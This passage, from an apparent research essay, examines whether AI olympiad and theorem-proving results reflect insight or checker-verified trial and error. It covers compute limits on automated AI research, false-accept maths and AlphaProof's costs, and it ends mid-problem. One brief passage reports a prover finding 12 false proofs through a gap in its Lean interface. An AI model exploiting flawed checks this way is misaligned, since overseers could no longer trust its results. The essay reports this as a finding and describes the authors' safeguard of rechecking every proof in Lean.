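# What AI olympiad and theorem-proving results show about insight without costly trial and error

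## What counts as insight, and what counts as trial and error

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics competition for school students, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. A system can find the decisive step of such a proof more or less directly, or it can try a very large number of steps and keep whichever one a checking program accepts. The finished proof may look the same either way, but the second method takes much more computation. This difference matters when each try is expensive, as in machine learning research, where testing an idea can mean training a model.

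### The claim that better researchers need fewer experiments

AI companies are giving their own models a growing share of their research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. But testing whether an idea works also takes experiments, and these need computing power, which stays scarce however many automated researchers a company has. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting, unless each could learn more from fewer experiments.

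Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that although compute for experiments is probably the most important bottleneck on automated AI research, good enough researchers would get at least ten times as much out of that compute. Part of this gain would come from writing fewer bugs, checking more before running experiments, and skipping experiments that teach nothing. Colleagues at AI labs agreed that this alone should reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. The rest would come from better intuition about how experiments will turn out. An intern at a leading lab told Aschenbrenner of spending months suggesting experiments to a senior researcher, who kept replying that there was no need because the result was already predictable. Aschenbrenner thinks AI systems could become superhuman at such predictions, since they could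 read the entire machine learning literature and train on the outcomes of millions of experiments.

The evidence here is anecdote and informal talk among researchers. Even on Aschenbrenner's account, the intuition that makes some trials unnecessary comes from earlier trials. The senior researcher's foresight came from years of running experiments, and superhuman foresight would come from millions of results that somebody had to produce first.

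The claim can at least be put as a number. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of skill at designing and interpreting experiments, defines that skill as a multiplier on compute. A researcher who reaches an expert's score in 20 hours of computing, when the expert took 40, has twice the expert's "taste". The paper also explains that prediction matters because a researcher who can accurately predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it.

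Aschenbrenner reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why, if more research effort speeds things up so much, tens of thousands of academics contribute less to frontier progress than perhaps a thousand people inside the labs. Bradbury's answer is that the academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that they also work on the wrong things and can't see what the labs already know. Because academics lack both compute and the labs' knowledge, comparing them with lab researchers can't show how much each matters.

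Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for the research institute Epoch AI, that the largest algorithmic gains showed their worth only at large scale. Aschenbrenner cites the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a breakthrough that needed little compute, because its inventors trained the original on eight chips for a few days. Josephson counts it as support for the essay's argument, because its gain of 10 to 50 times appears only with a lot of compute. Both can be right, since the transformer took little compute to invent but a lot to show its full value. To recognize that value without large experiments, a researcher with superb intuition would have had to see past the small-scale results. Josephson's own team could test only a small model, of 165 million parameters, and relied on the literature for the rest, so the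 evidence for the general pattern is only suggestive.

Economists have a standard way of making the doubt precise. Epoch AI applied it to AI research, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through the numbers:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and α sets the relative weight of compute and thinking. ρ sets how well thinking can replace compute. When ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows, so Y cannot exceed α^(1/ρ) × K, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. If α is one half and K is 1, a ρ of −0.4 limits Y to about 6 times today's pace, and a ρ of −0.2 limits it to about 32 times.

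Epoch had no estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used a figure from American manufacturing, −0.4, as an example. Forethought, a research organisation, objects that factory data measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter ones, and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. It favours a value between −0.2 and 0. Even so, it gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year.

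In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly whether thinking can replace compute, using 27 yearly observations from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Thinking can replace compute if σ is above 1, but compute limits progress if σ is below 1. When they treated raw compute as the input, σ was 2.58. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates point in opposite directions, though they use much the same data, and both required Whitfill and Wu to assume a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute. A year later, Chan and colleagues still call the evidence mixed. In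 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also leave the question open, saying that experiments could be the bottleneck if they and model capabilities are strong complements.

*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if compute does limit AI research, an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than the best human's isn't worth running at all, because the scarce chips should go to the best ideas available. It becomes useful only once it can predict more accurately than the best person which experiments will work. People turn to mathematics to judge whether AI systems have that kind of foresight or can only try everything.

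### Why mathematics comes into it

Olympiad problems seem to demand foresight. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped to score Google DeepMind's solutions in 2024, called one non-obvious construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* includes a 2025 statement by the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who gave two reasons for taking the contest seriously. He said the problems need sustained creative thinking, because they take top humans about 100 minutes each, while those in the easiest benchmark he considered take a few seconds. He also said the answers are hard to verify, because they are proofs several pages long.

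Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad face six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, over two sessions of 4.5 hours each (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum is 42. In 2024 a gold medal took 29 points, and 58 of the 609 contestants won one. AI scores have risen since 2024. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports the 2025 scores and one perfect score for 2026, and The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports a second.

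| Contest | System | Score out of 42 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind, AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Google DeepMind |
| July 2025 | Google DeepMind, a version of Gemini | 35 | Chen |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, an experimental model | 35 | Chen |
| July 2026 | Xiaohongshu (RedNote), dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Chen |
| July 2026 | Huawei | 42 | The Standard |

Human contestants write their proofs in ordinary language, and human graders read them. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step and reject any that doesn't follow. This protects against a familiar weakness of language models, which can produce a plausible argument with a false step in the middle. But someone must first translate the problem into Lean, as Google DeepMind's staff did by hand for the 2024 contest. When a machine does the translation, it is called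 autoformalization.

Formal proofs also suit reinforcement learning, the training method behind most of these results. Wei described it to Scientific American as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad, so that the model becomes more likely to repeat the good. Because Lean checks proofs automatically, a model can attempt proofs and learn from the results millions of times without a human grader. Proofs in ordinary language have no such automatic check, and they can be mostly right with some errors, which makes the reward harder to define.

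This is also why Olympiad results need careful reading. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that "experiments" in mathematics are cheap, fast and digital. Given enough tries, mathematics is therefore one of the easiest subjects in which to succeed without insight, even though it seems to require the most.

### Where trial and error can occur

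A trial means making and testing one candidate, which can be a single proof step, a whole proof or an experiment. A checker is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate, such as Lean, a human grader or a second language model acting as judge. Verified search means producing many candidates and keeping those that a checker accepts. Insight means reaching a correct and non-obvious step in few attempts, without a checker's feedback on the failed ones. This definition counts attempts, and leaves out understanding and inner experience, because a machine learning lab pays for each failed experiment. Insight is also a matter of degree, since a system with some insight still searches, but less.

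Any count of trial and error must include training, search during the attempt, and selection by a checker. AlphaProof practised on millions of problems in the weeks before the contest, searched over possible proof steps during it, and kept what the checker, Lean, accepted.

Training is the easiest of these to overlook because it happens before anyone sees the system solve a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a system goes through ten million trials in training and then solves ten thousand problems, each at the first attempt. Every solution looks like insight, but the system went through a thousand training trials for each problem it solved. That may be well worthwhile in mathematics, but if each trial were instead a machine learning experiment costing $1,000, training would cost $10 billion.

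The skill is still real, just as it is for olympiad contestants, some of whom train for thousands of hours. But the training changes what we can infer about a new field. A skill built through millions of low-compute trials will help in machine learning research only if it transfers from mathematics, or if small, low-compute experiments can teach it.

A system can search during an attempt in several ways. It may write many whole proofs in parallel, or explore one proof step by step and back out of dead ends. It may also try ideas within a single long stretch of reasoning, where an outsider sees only the answer, not the abandoned ideas. Computation used during the attempt is called test-time compute, and the OpenAI team told Scientific American that it scaled this up towards the end of its Olympiad project. A system can also train during the attempt, which blurs the line between search and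 training. During the 2024 contest, AlphaProof kept training on variations of the problems it was trying to solve, a practice known as test-time reinforcement learning.

Selection is separate from search, because a set of candidate proofs is of little use to a system that can't tell which one is right. If two systems each write the same hundred proofs and only one proof is correct, the system that can check them in Lean will submit that one. The other has to rely on its own judgement and may well submit a wrong one.

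### Four tests

The simplest test for insight is to give a model one attempt at a problem, without a checker, and see whether its answer is right. If it is, the answer wasn't selected from several finished attempts. But the model may have seen a near-copy of the problem in training, or searched at length in its reasoning before answering, so a correct answer is stronger evidence of insight when the problem is new and the amount of reasoning is known.

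Replacing the model with a random or rule-based guesser, while keeping the same checker and computing budget, often shows how much the model contributes. If the guesser solves nearly as many problems, the checker and budget account for most of the success. If it solves almost none, the model's proposals contribute substantially, though they may still depend on heavy training. The gap also depends on how good the guesser is, so a weak one can make the model's contribution look larger than it is.

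Aschenbrenner's claim is about a trend, which can be measured by counting how many attempts successive models need to get the same result. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Skill has replaced search if a newer model achieves in one attempt what its predecessor needed a hundred for, but not if scores rise only because developers allow more attempts. One attempt by a recent model may contain more reasoning than a hundred by an old one, so the comparison also has to account for the length of each attempt.

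The last kind of success is on problems where the work can't be checked quickly. This is the closest to what a machine learning lab faces and the hardest to find evidence on. Olympiad proofs in ordinary language are a partial example. Wei presented OpenAI's result as a step beyond training on clear-cut, verifiable rewards, but an expert can still check such a proof by reading it. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can also test changes to AI systems quickly, which is true for small models. But a frontier training run can take three months or more. Josephson argues that the most valuable changes help only at that scale, and if so, a full run may be the only reliable way to test them.

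## What a reliable checker adds to guessing, in theory

A checker can turn many poor guesses into one good answer, but only if it passes wrong guesses less often than the system makes right ones. Because poor guesses can still lead to a correct answer this way, a correct answer alone is little evidence of how good the guesses were.

### Guessing with a perfect checker

Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a problem is right. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

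1 − (1 − p)^k

The average number of attempts needed, E, includes the first attempt, which the system always makes. That attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and the system is then back where it started, with an average of E attempts still to go. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

If p is 1/1,000, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average. But 1,000 attempts give only a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000.

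All of this assumes that something can recognise a right answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measures finding a right answer separately from recognising it. Coverage is another name for pass@k, and precision is how often the system can pick the right attempt from all those it made. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from a range of language models. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. They point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability, even a tiny one, would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. That includes a program typing at random. So if the checker is perfect and nobody reports the number of attempts, a solved problem is compatible with almost any value of p.

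Precision improved much less. On competition-style mathematics problems, the coverage of another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to select the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. The largest improvement in success rate over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Almost every problem had at least one correct answer among the 10,000 attempts, but these methods often failed to select it.

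### What false accepts do

Now give the checker two error rates. It accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. In a million attempts at p = 1/1,000, about 1,000 are right and 999,000 are wrong. If t is 1 and f is 1%, the checker accepts all 1,000 right answers along with 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 9% of what it accepts is right. In general the share is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

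If the checker also misses most right answers, so that t is 0.2, it accepts 200 right answers and the same 9,990 wrong ones, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls to about 2%. The share is this low even with a checker that is correct 99% of the time, because wrong answers outnumber right ones by 999 to 1.

More attempts don't repair this, because each new batch adds right and wrong acceptances in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of success for a system that submits one accepted answer at random. It is the share above, multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts anything at all. With t at 1, the formula gives these results for p = 1/1,000:

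| Attempts | Success with a perfect checker | Success with 1% false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 9% |

The checker's errors hardly matter when there are few attempts, since it will probably accept nothing, but they matter more than anything else when there are many. The 9% ceiling rises only if f falls or p rises. Cutting f to 0.1% lifts it to 50%, while raising p to 1/10 lifts it to 92%. Better guesses therefore both save attempts and make an unreliable checker more trustworthy.

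False rejects are a milder problem. If f is zero, every accepted answer is right whatever t is, and a t of 0.2 only means five times as many attempts. Lean is close to this ideal, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. Software tests are further from it. Brown and colleagues ran the programming benchmark's own list of correct solutions through its tests, and at least one correct solution failed for 35 of 122 problems.

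Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for the ceiling in practice. They checked programs with the ordinary tests from two programming benchmarks, and used much larger test suites to find out which programs really worked. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with infinitely many attempts.

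They also show why stopping early can be better. Their model divides tasks into easy ones, which Llama 3.1 8B gets right 87% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets right 13% of the time. The checker passes every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The chance that a task is hard starts at 42%, then rises to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. A third attempt would then have a 15% chance of producing an accepted right program and a 21% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best policy is to give up after two rejections, even if further attempts would take no time or compute.

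The false-accept rate also depends on which model is guessing. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass one benchmark's tests rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports the same pattern when language models do the checking. These findings are compatible with those of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which depends on p as well as f. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and f is 1.5%, 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and f is 31%, only about 3% are. So a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch even though its accepted programs are more likely to be right.

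A second checker helps less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. If it had the same 1% false-accept rate but erred independently, only one wrong answer in 10,000 would pass both, and the share of right answers among those accepted would rise from 9% to 91%. In practice, judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark got past at least six of eight model judges. Iyengar proves that, when attempts are plentiful, majority voting among judges helps only if it lowers the ratio of f to t. Extra votes made almost no difference on that benchmark, but they helped on a set of graduate-level science questions.

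Combining different kinds of check works better than repeating one. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) usually got better results when they kept only answers that passed several differently designed checks. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports gains from scoring on a finer scale, repeating the evaluation and judging each criterion separately. Such methods lower f, but nobody has shown that they can make a model judge nearly as reliable as Lean.

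### When checking is easier than finding

Verified search depends on checking an answer being easier than finding one, as it is for proofs. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes finding a proof as discovering a whole chain of deductions that fits together, while checking one only requires confirming that each step is valid.

Song and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement, the generation-verification gap. They take a model's average score, keep only the answers that a checker rates highly, and see how much the average rises. For one problem and a yes-or-no checker, the gap is

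pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p

This gap is positive whenever t is greater than f, so a checker is of some use if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. In the example with p = 1/1,000 and f = 1%, the gap is 9 percentage points, which is a large improvement, but most accepted answers are still wrong.

When models checked their own answers, the smallest ones gained almost nothing on mathematics problems. With the more stable ways of checking, the gain, measured as a share of the room left for improvement, grew steadily with the compute used for a model's initial training. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one percentage point at every model size, presumably because a model can't recognise a correct answer if it hasn't learned the fact.

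The most surprising result came from sudoku, which in its general form is hard to solve but easy to check. Of the four Qwen-2 models tested, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, only the largest could usefully check its own solutions to four-by-four puzzles. Filtering its solutions with those checks raised its accuracy from about 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because their training data included plenty of checked mathematics but little checked sudoku. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, but the result shows that a particular checker can fail at a task that is easy to check in principle.

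Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* applies the same idea to whole tasks. (He is not the Alexander Wei who presented OpenAI's olympiad result.) Some tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. Others take longer to check. Anyone can propose a new diet in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years. People can also make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a competition or a thorough set of tests for a program.

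His "verifier's law" holds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. By easy he means, among other things, that people agree on what a good solution is, that solutions can be checked in a few seconds and many at a time, and that the results contain little noise. As evidence, he observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he also notes that it would be hard for a benchmark without these properties to become popular. If nearly all benchmarks are easy to verify, results on them can't show how AI would do on tasks that aren't.

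### The price of a trial

Machine learning research meets some of Wei's conditions, since researchers often agree on what a better model is, but it doesn't meet the condition on speed. Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), says that to practice, a system must be able to start again, make many attempts and be rewarded for good ones. Training runs are too expensive to allow many attempts.

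If generating a candidate takes almost no time or compute and testing it takes an amount c, finding a right answer with a perfect checker takes c/p on average, where p is the chance that a candidate is right. At p = 1/1,000 and one second per test, the average is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If each test is a training run of 1,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), the average is a million GPU-hours.

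In the first case, either raising p tenfold or making the check ten times faster cuts the average to 100 seconds, so a fast checker can substitute for insight. In the second case, the test is the training run itself. If only the full run gives a reliable answer, c is fixed, and only raising p can reduce the total. A tenfold rise in p would save 900,000 GPU-hours.

A laboratory would naturally try small runs first. Suppose a small run takes 10 GPU-hours, passes every good idea and passes 1% of bad ones. On average the laboratory then needs 1,000 small runs and 11 full ones, or about 21,000 GPU-hours instead of a million. The small runs act as an imperfect checker that raises p from 0.1% to 9% among the ideas that reach a full run. If they pass only a fifth of the good ideas, the total grows to about 101,000 GPU-hours. And if good ideas show their benefit only at full scale, as Josephson argues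 of the largest gains, the small runs reject nearly all of them (t is close to zero). The value of insight in machine learning therefore depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones.

### Where the model is too simple

The formulas treat p as one number, but it varies widely between problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from one mathematics benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar calculates from the measured success rates that the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the remaining chance of failure on any single problem shrinks exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over a benchmark, progress can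 be much slower, because a few problems with a minuscule p stay unsolved even after very many attempts.

Because problems differ in difficulty, it also helps to know which ones to try. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) starts from the extra chance of success that one more attempt adds after k others, p(1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This is largest when p is 1/(k + 1), so the next attempt helps most on a problem of middling difficulty and very little on a hopeless one. When Bae gave an allocation method a related model's past success rates on the same problems, the share solved on the hardest set rose from 14% to 27% without more attempts in total. Without such information, no method beat taking the unsolved problems in turn. The benefit nearly vanished once the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers. Aschenbrenner's senior researcher, who could tell in advance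 which experiments weren't worth running, had this kind of information.

Attempts may also resemble one another. Repeated samples from one model are statistically independent, but if the model has a blind spot, p is tiny for every sample. Iyengar found that even two models from different companies got stuck on largely the same problems, so splitting the attempts between them added 1.6 percentage points instead of the 5 expected if their failures were independent. In research, where people and AI systems often develop new ideas from old ones, a thousand variations on one bad idea may be worth little more than a single trial.

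Checking partial progress has the opposite effect. If a system gets each step of a ten-step proof right half the time, and learns only whether whole proofs pass, p is 1/1,024 and it needs 1,024 proofs on average. If a checker confirms each step before the system goes on, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in total, even though it is no better at guessing. Real proofs are harder than this, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads anywhere, so a search can follow valid steps into a dead end. Even so, the example shows why a count of finished proofs can hide most of the trial and error. It also suggests another reason why training runs are hard to search over, since a failed run often gives little sign of which part of the idea was wrong.

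### The number that theory can't supply

None of this gives the value of p for a real problem. That value depends on the model, the problem and the length of an attempt, and it can be estimated only from records of attempts. But Schaeffer and colleagues note that n samples can't measure success rates below 1/n. By the basic formula, 10,000 failures in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above about 3 in 10,000, so the problem might be impossible for the model, or the next 10,000 attempts might solve it.

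A single success is also hard to interpret. If a system solves a problem on its first attempt, p is probably not tiny, but a p of 5% would still produce that result one time in twenty. The number of problems tried matters too. If developers try 1,000 open problems once each, and p is 1/1,000 for each, they should expect about one success. That success would look like a flash of insight on its own, so the failures on the other 999 problems need to be counted as well.

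## How AlphaProof searched for formal proofs, and what it cost

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof for the 2024 Olympiad. Its developers published its search settings and its success rates at several levels of compute, which allows an unusually full count of its trial and error. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system modelled on AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi. In AlphaProof, a move is a step in a Lean proof, and the system wins when Lean accepts the whole proof. In *DeepMind’s latest*, Thomas Hubert describes the aim as learning this game "through trial and error".

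### Eighty million practice problems

A proof program needs theorems to practise on, whereas a chess program can practise by playing itself. People have written far fewer theorems in Lean than in ordinary language, so Google DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that this produced 80 million Lean statements, or about 80 for each original problem.

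Some of the translations were wrong but could still serve as practice. If Gemini left out a condition that made a theorem true, AlphaProof could try to disprove the faulty version, and Lean would check the disproof as strictly as any proof. In a contest, the same mistake would have the system working on the wrong problem.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which describes a later, much smaller open-source prover of similar design, lists the compute that AlphaProof's developers reported. Translation took 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and the main reinforcement learning took 80,000. With 80 million statements, that averages about 1.8 minutes of chip time to produce each statement and 1.4 minutes to train on it. Although Lean could check proofs reliably and with little compute, more than half of this compute went into producing statements to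 prove.

### How the search works

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Hubert and colleagues trained it first on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. Given a goal to prove, the network proposes next steps and estimates how much of the proof remains.

A search begins with the theorem as its only goal and then repeats a cycle called a simulation. The program follows the steps that look most promising so far until it reaches a goal it hasn't explored. The network proposes six steps there, Lean runs them, and the program discards any that fail. The program then uses the network's estimate for the new goal to update the estimates for the goals that led to it, which guide the next simulation. Each proposed step is therefore a trial that Lean checks immediately.

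Some steps split a goal into parts. For example, to prove that two non-negative whole numbers n and m satisfy n × m = 0 exactly when n or m is zero, a prover can split each number into the cases zero and positive, which gives four cases in total. The program needs to find only one step that works for each goal, but it must prove every part that the step creates.

Working on the parts of a proof independently saves a lot of guessing, for the same reason that checking a proof step by step does. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof prioritizes the part that looks hardest, because the longest branch determines when the whole proof is finished.

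Kripner and Straka measured how much of such a search is wasted in their own prover. In a representative run, duplicate proposals reduced the number of different steps available at 32% of positions, and 18% of otherwise valid steps led back to a goal already on the same path. One proof of a simple algebraic identity had 30 steps, of which only 3 were necessary.

Kripner and Straka also found that a formal checker can have gaps. An early version of the software connecting their prover to Lean skipped part of the checking, and the search found 12 false proofs that passed. Lean itself rejects the example they print. A system that tries enormous numbers of steps is likely to find any such gap, so they recheck every finished proof directly in Lean.

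### Learning from its own proofs

AlphaProof used the steps of each proof it found as training examples. It could store up to 60 million of these steps, 200 times the number of human-written steps from Mathlib. The main training consisted of a million updates to the network, each using 4,096 examples, a tenth of which came from Mathlib.

A scheduler, which the developers call the matchmaker, chose what to attempt. Half the time it had the system try to disprove a statement instead of proving it. After eight attempts at a statement, it used the results to decide how often to retry it. It dropped disproved statements and almost never retried those the system proved every time. It retried statements the system had never settled a tenth as often as those the system sometimes solved. This fits Bae's finding that another attempt helps most on a problem of medium difficulty.

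The scheduler also raised a statement's search budget after each failed attempt, starting at 250 simulations and adding 17% each time, up to a limit of 16,000. A statement would reach the limit after 27 failures, by which time the system would have run about 100,000 simulations on it.

These settings allow a rough estimate of the trial and error in training. If each simulation proposes six steps, a search of 250 simulations tries about 1,500 steps. One such search for each of the 80 million statements would try about 120 billion steps. The real total could be well above or below this.

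A system that learns only from finished proofs learns nothing from a problem it always fails to prove. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning therefore gave it variants to practise on, numbering in the millions according to Hubert and colleagues. Training on proofs of easier variants changed the network, which could then propose better steps for the original problem. This can raise p, the chance in the earlier formulas that an attempt succeeds, whereas ordinary search only adds attempts. But it does so through more trial and error, and for one problem at a time. At the highest reported budget of 500 TPU-days per problem, 160 problems would use as much compute as all of the main reinforcement learning.

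### What extra compute bought

In their paper's supplement, Hubert and colleagues report the share of past Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved at each of four compute budgets. The two larger budgets include test-time reinforcement learning.

| Compute per problem | Multiple of smallest budget | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 1 | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
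| 12 TPU-hours | 360 | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | 36,000 | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | 360,000 | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The largest budget, 500 days of chip time, is 360,000 times the smallest, 2 minutes. If a chip cost $2 an hour, an attempt would cost about 7 cents at the smallest budget and $24,000 at the largest.

The first row is the best evidence here for something like insight. In 2 TPU-minutes, AlphaProof solved more than half as many problems in each subject as in 500 TPU-days, and 62% as many in algebra. After training, the network's proposals were good enough to solve many problems almost immediately. Even these quick attempts used Lean's feedback on failed steps, so they don't meet the strict definition of insight. The 2 TPU-minutes also exclude training, and some of the million problems that Google DeepMind translated may closely resemble past Olympiad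 problems.

The results in the lower rows look much more like trial and error. In number theory, multiplying the search by 360 raised the solve rate by 23 percentage points, and multiplying the compute by another 1,000 added only 14 more. In combinatorics, about four in five problems remained unsolved even after the full 360,000-fold increase.

The table adds test-time reinforcement learning and a hundredfold increase in compute at the same step, so the figures can't show how much each contributed. Results from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students in the United States and Canada, suggest that the retraining matters. In linear algebra, 360 times as much search raised the solve rate only from 16.5% to 16.7%. With test-time reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 27.8% at 50 TPU-days and 38.9% at 500. But these percentages are consistent with a set of about 18 problems,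 so each of the last two increases may represent only two problems. The Olympiad results are mixed. With test-time reinforcement learning, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute more than doubled in algebra but halved in number theory.

*NanoProof* gives a rough idea of what a similar search achieves with much less training. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning alone took about 17,000 times as much compute as all the training and testing of NanoProof's final system. That system solved 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate mathematics, with 16 attempts at each. But Kripner and Straka, who built it, say it isn't good enough for Olympiad or Putnam problems. A tree search with Lean as its checker is therefore not enough by itself, and AlphaProof's heavily trained network must have contributed a lot. The comparison doesn't show exactly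 how much, because NanoProof's network is also smaller and its search budget is much lower than AlphaProof's largest.

### The 2024 contest

The contest was a better test than past problems because its problems were new. People first translated them into Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 proved the geometry problem. Of the other five, AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, but neither combinatorics problem. One of its three proofs took minutes and the others up to three days, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024). The two systems earned full marks on all four solved problems, for a total of 28 points.

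This result seems typical of the system, since it is close to what the solve rates on past problems would predict. For two problems in algebra, one in number theory and two in combinatorics, those rates give an average of 2.6 solved at 500 TPU-days and 1.5 at 2 TPU-minutes. The long computation therefore probably raised a much weaker score to medal level.

Four of AlphaProof's five problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. Lean can't check a proof without a definite statement to prove, so the developers had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generate hundreds of candidate answers. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, these included the right answer every time. Gowers said the system ruled out many candidates by finding simple counterexamples and then worked on a shortlist. This is verified search applied to whole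 answers. Generating the right answer didn't always lead to a solution, since the candidates for one of the combinatorics problems included it and AlphaProof still couldn't prove it.

Problem 2 shows what a successful proof needed. The task is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stops changing once n is large enough. The only solution, a = b = 1, is easy to guess. The key to the proof is to consider remainders after division by ab + 1, which doesn't appear in the problem. There are infinitely many n for which ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, so if the greatest common divisor eventually stops changing, ab + 1 must divide it for every large n. But for some large n, aⁿ and bⁿ both leave a remainder of 1, so ab + 1 must also divide b + 1 and a + 1. That is possible only if a and b are both 1.

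AlphaProof's proof uses ab + 1 too. In a student's solution this would look like insight, but we can't tell from the finished proof how many other ideas the search tried first. The proof does contain some odd leftovers, such as an opening induction on the number 12, which the mathematician Floris van Doorn noticed when Eric Wieser of Google DeepMind announced the result to Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024). The substantive argument is all in the first case of that induction. The Lean developer Kim Morrison thought the strange syntax made AlphaProof look more like "AlphaZero doing self play against Lean" than a model trained on human proofs.

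Problem 6, which only five contestants solved, is about functions f on the rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of two equations must hold:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

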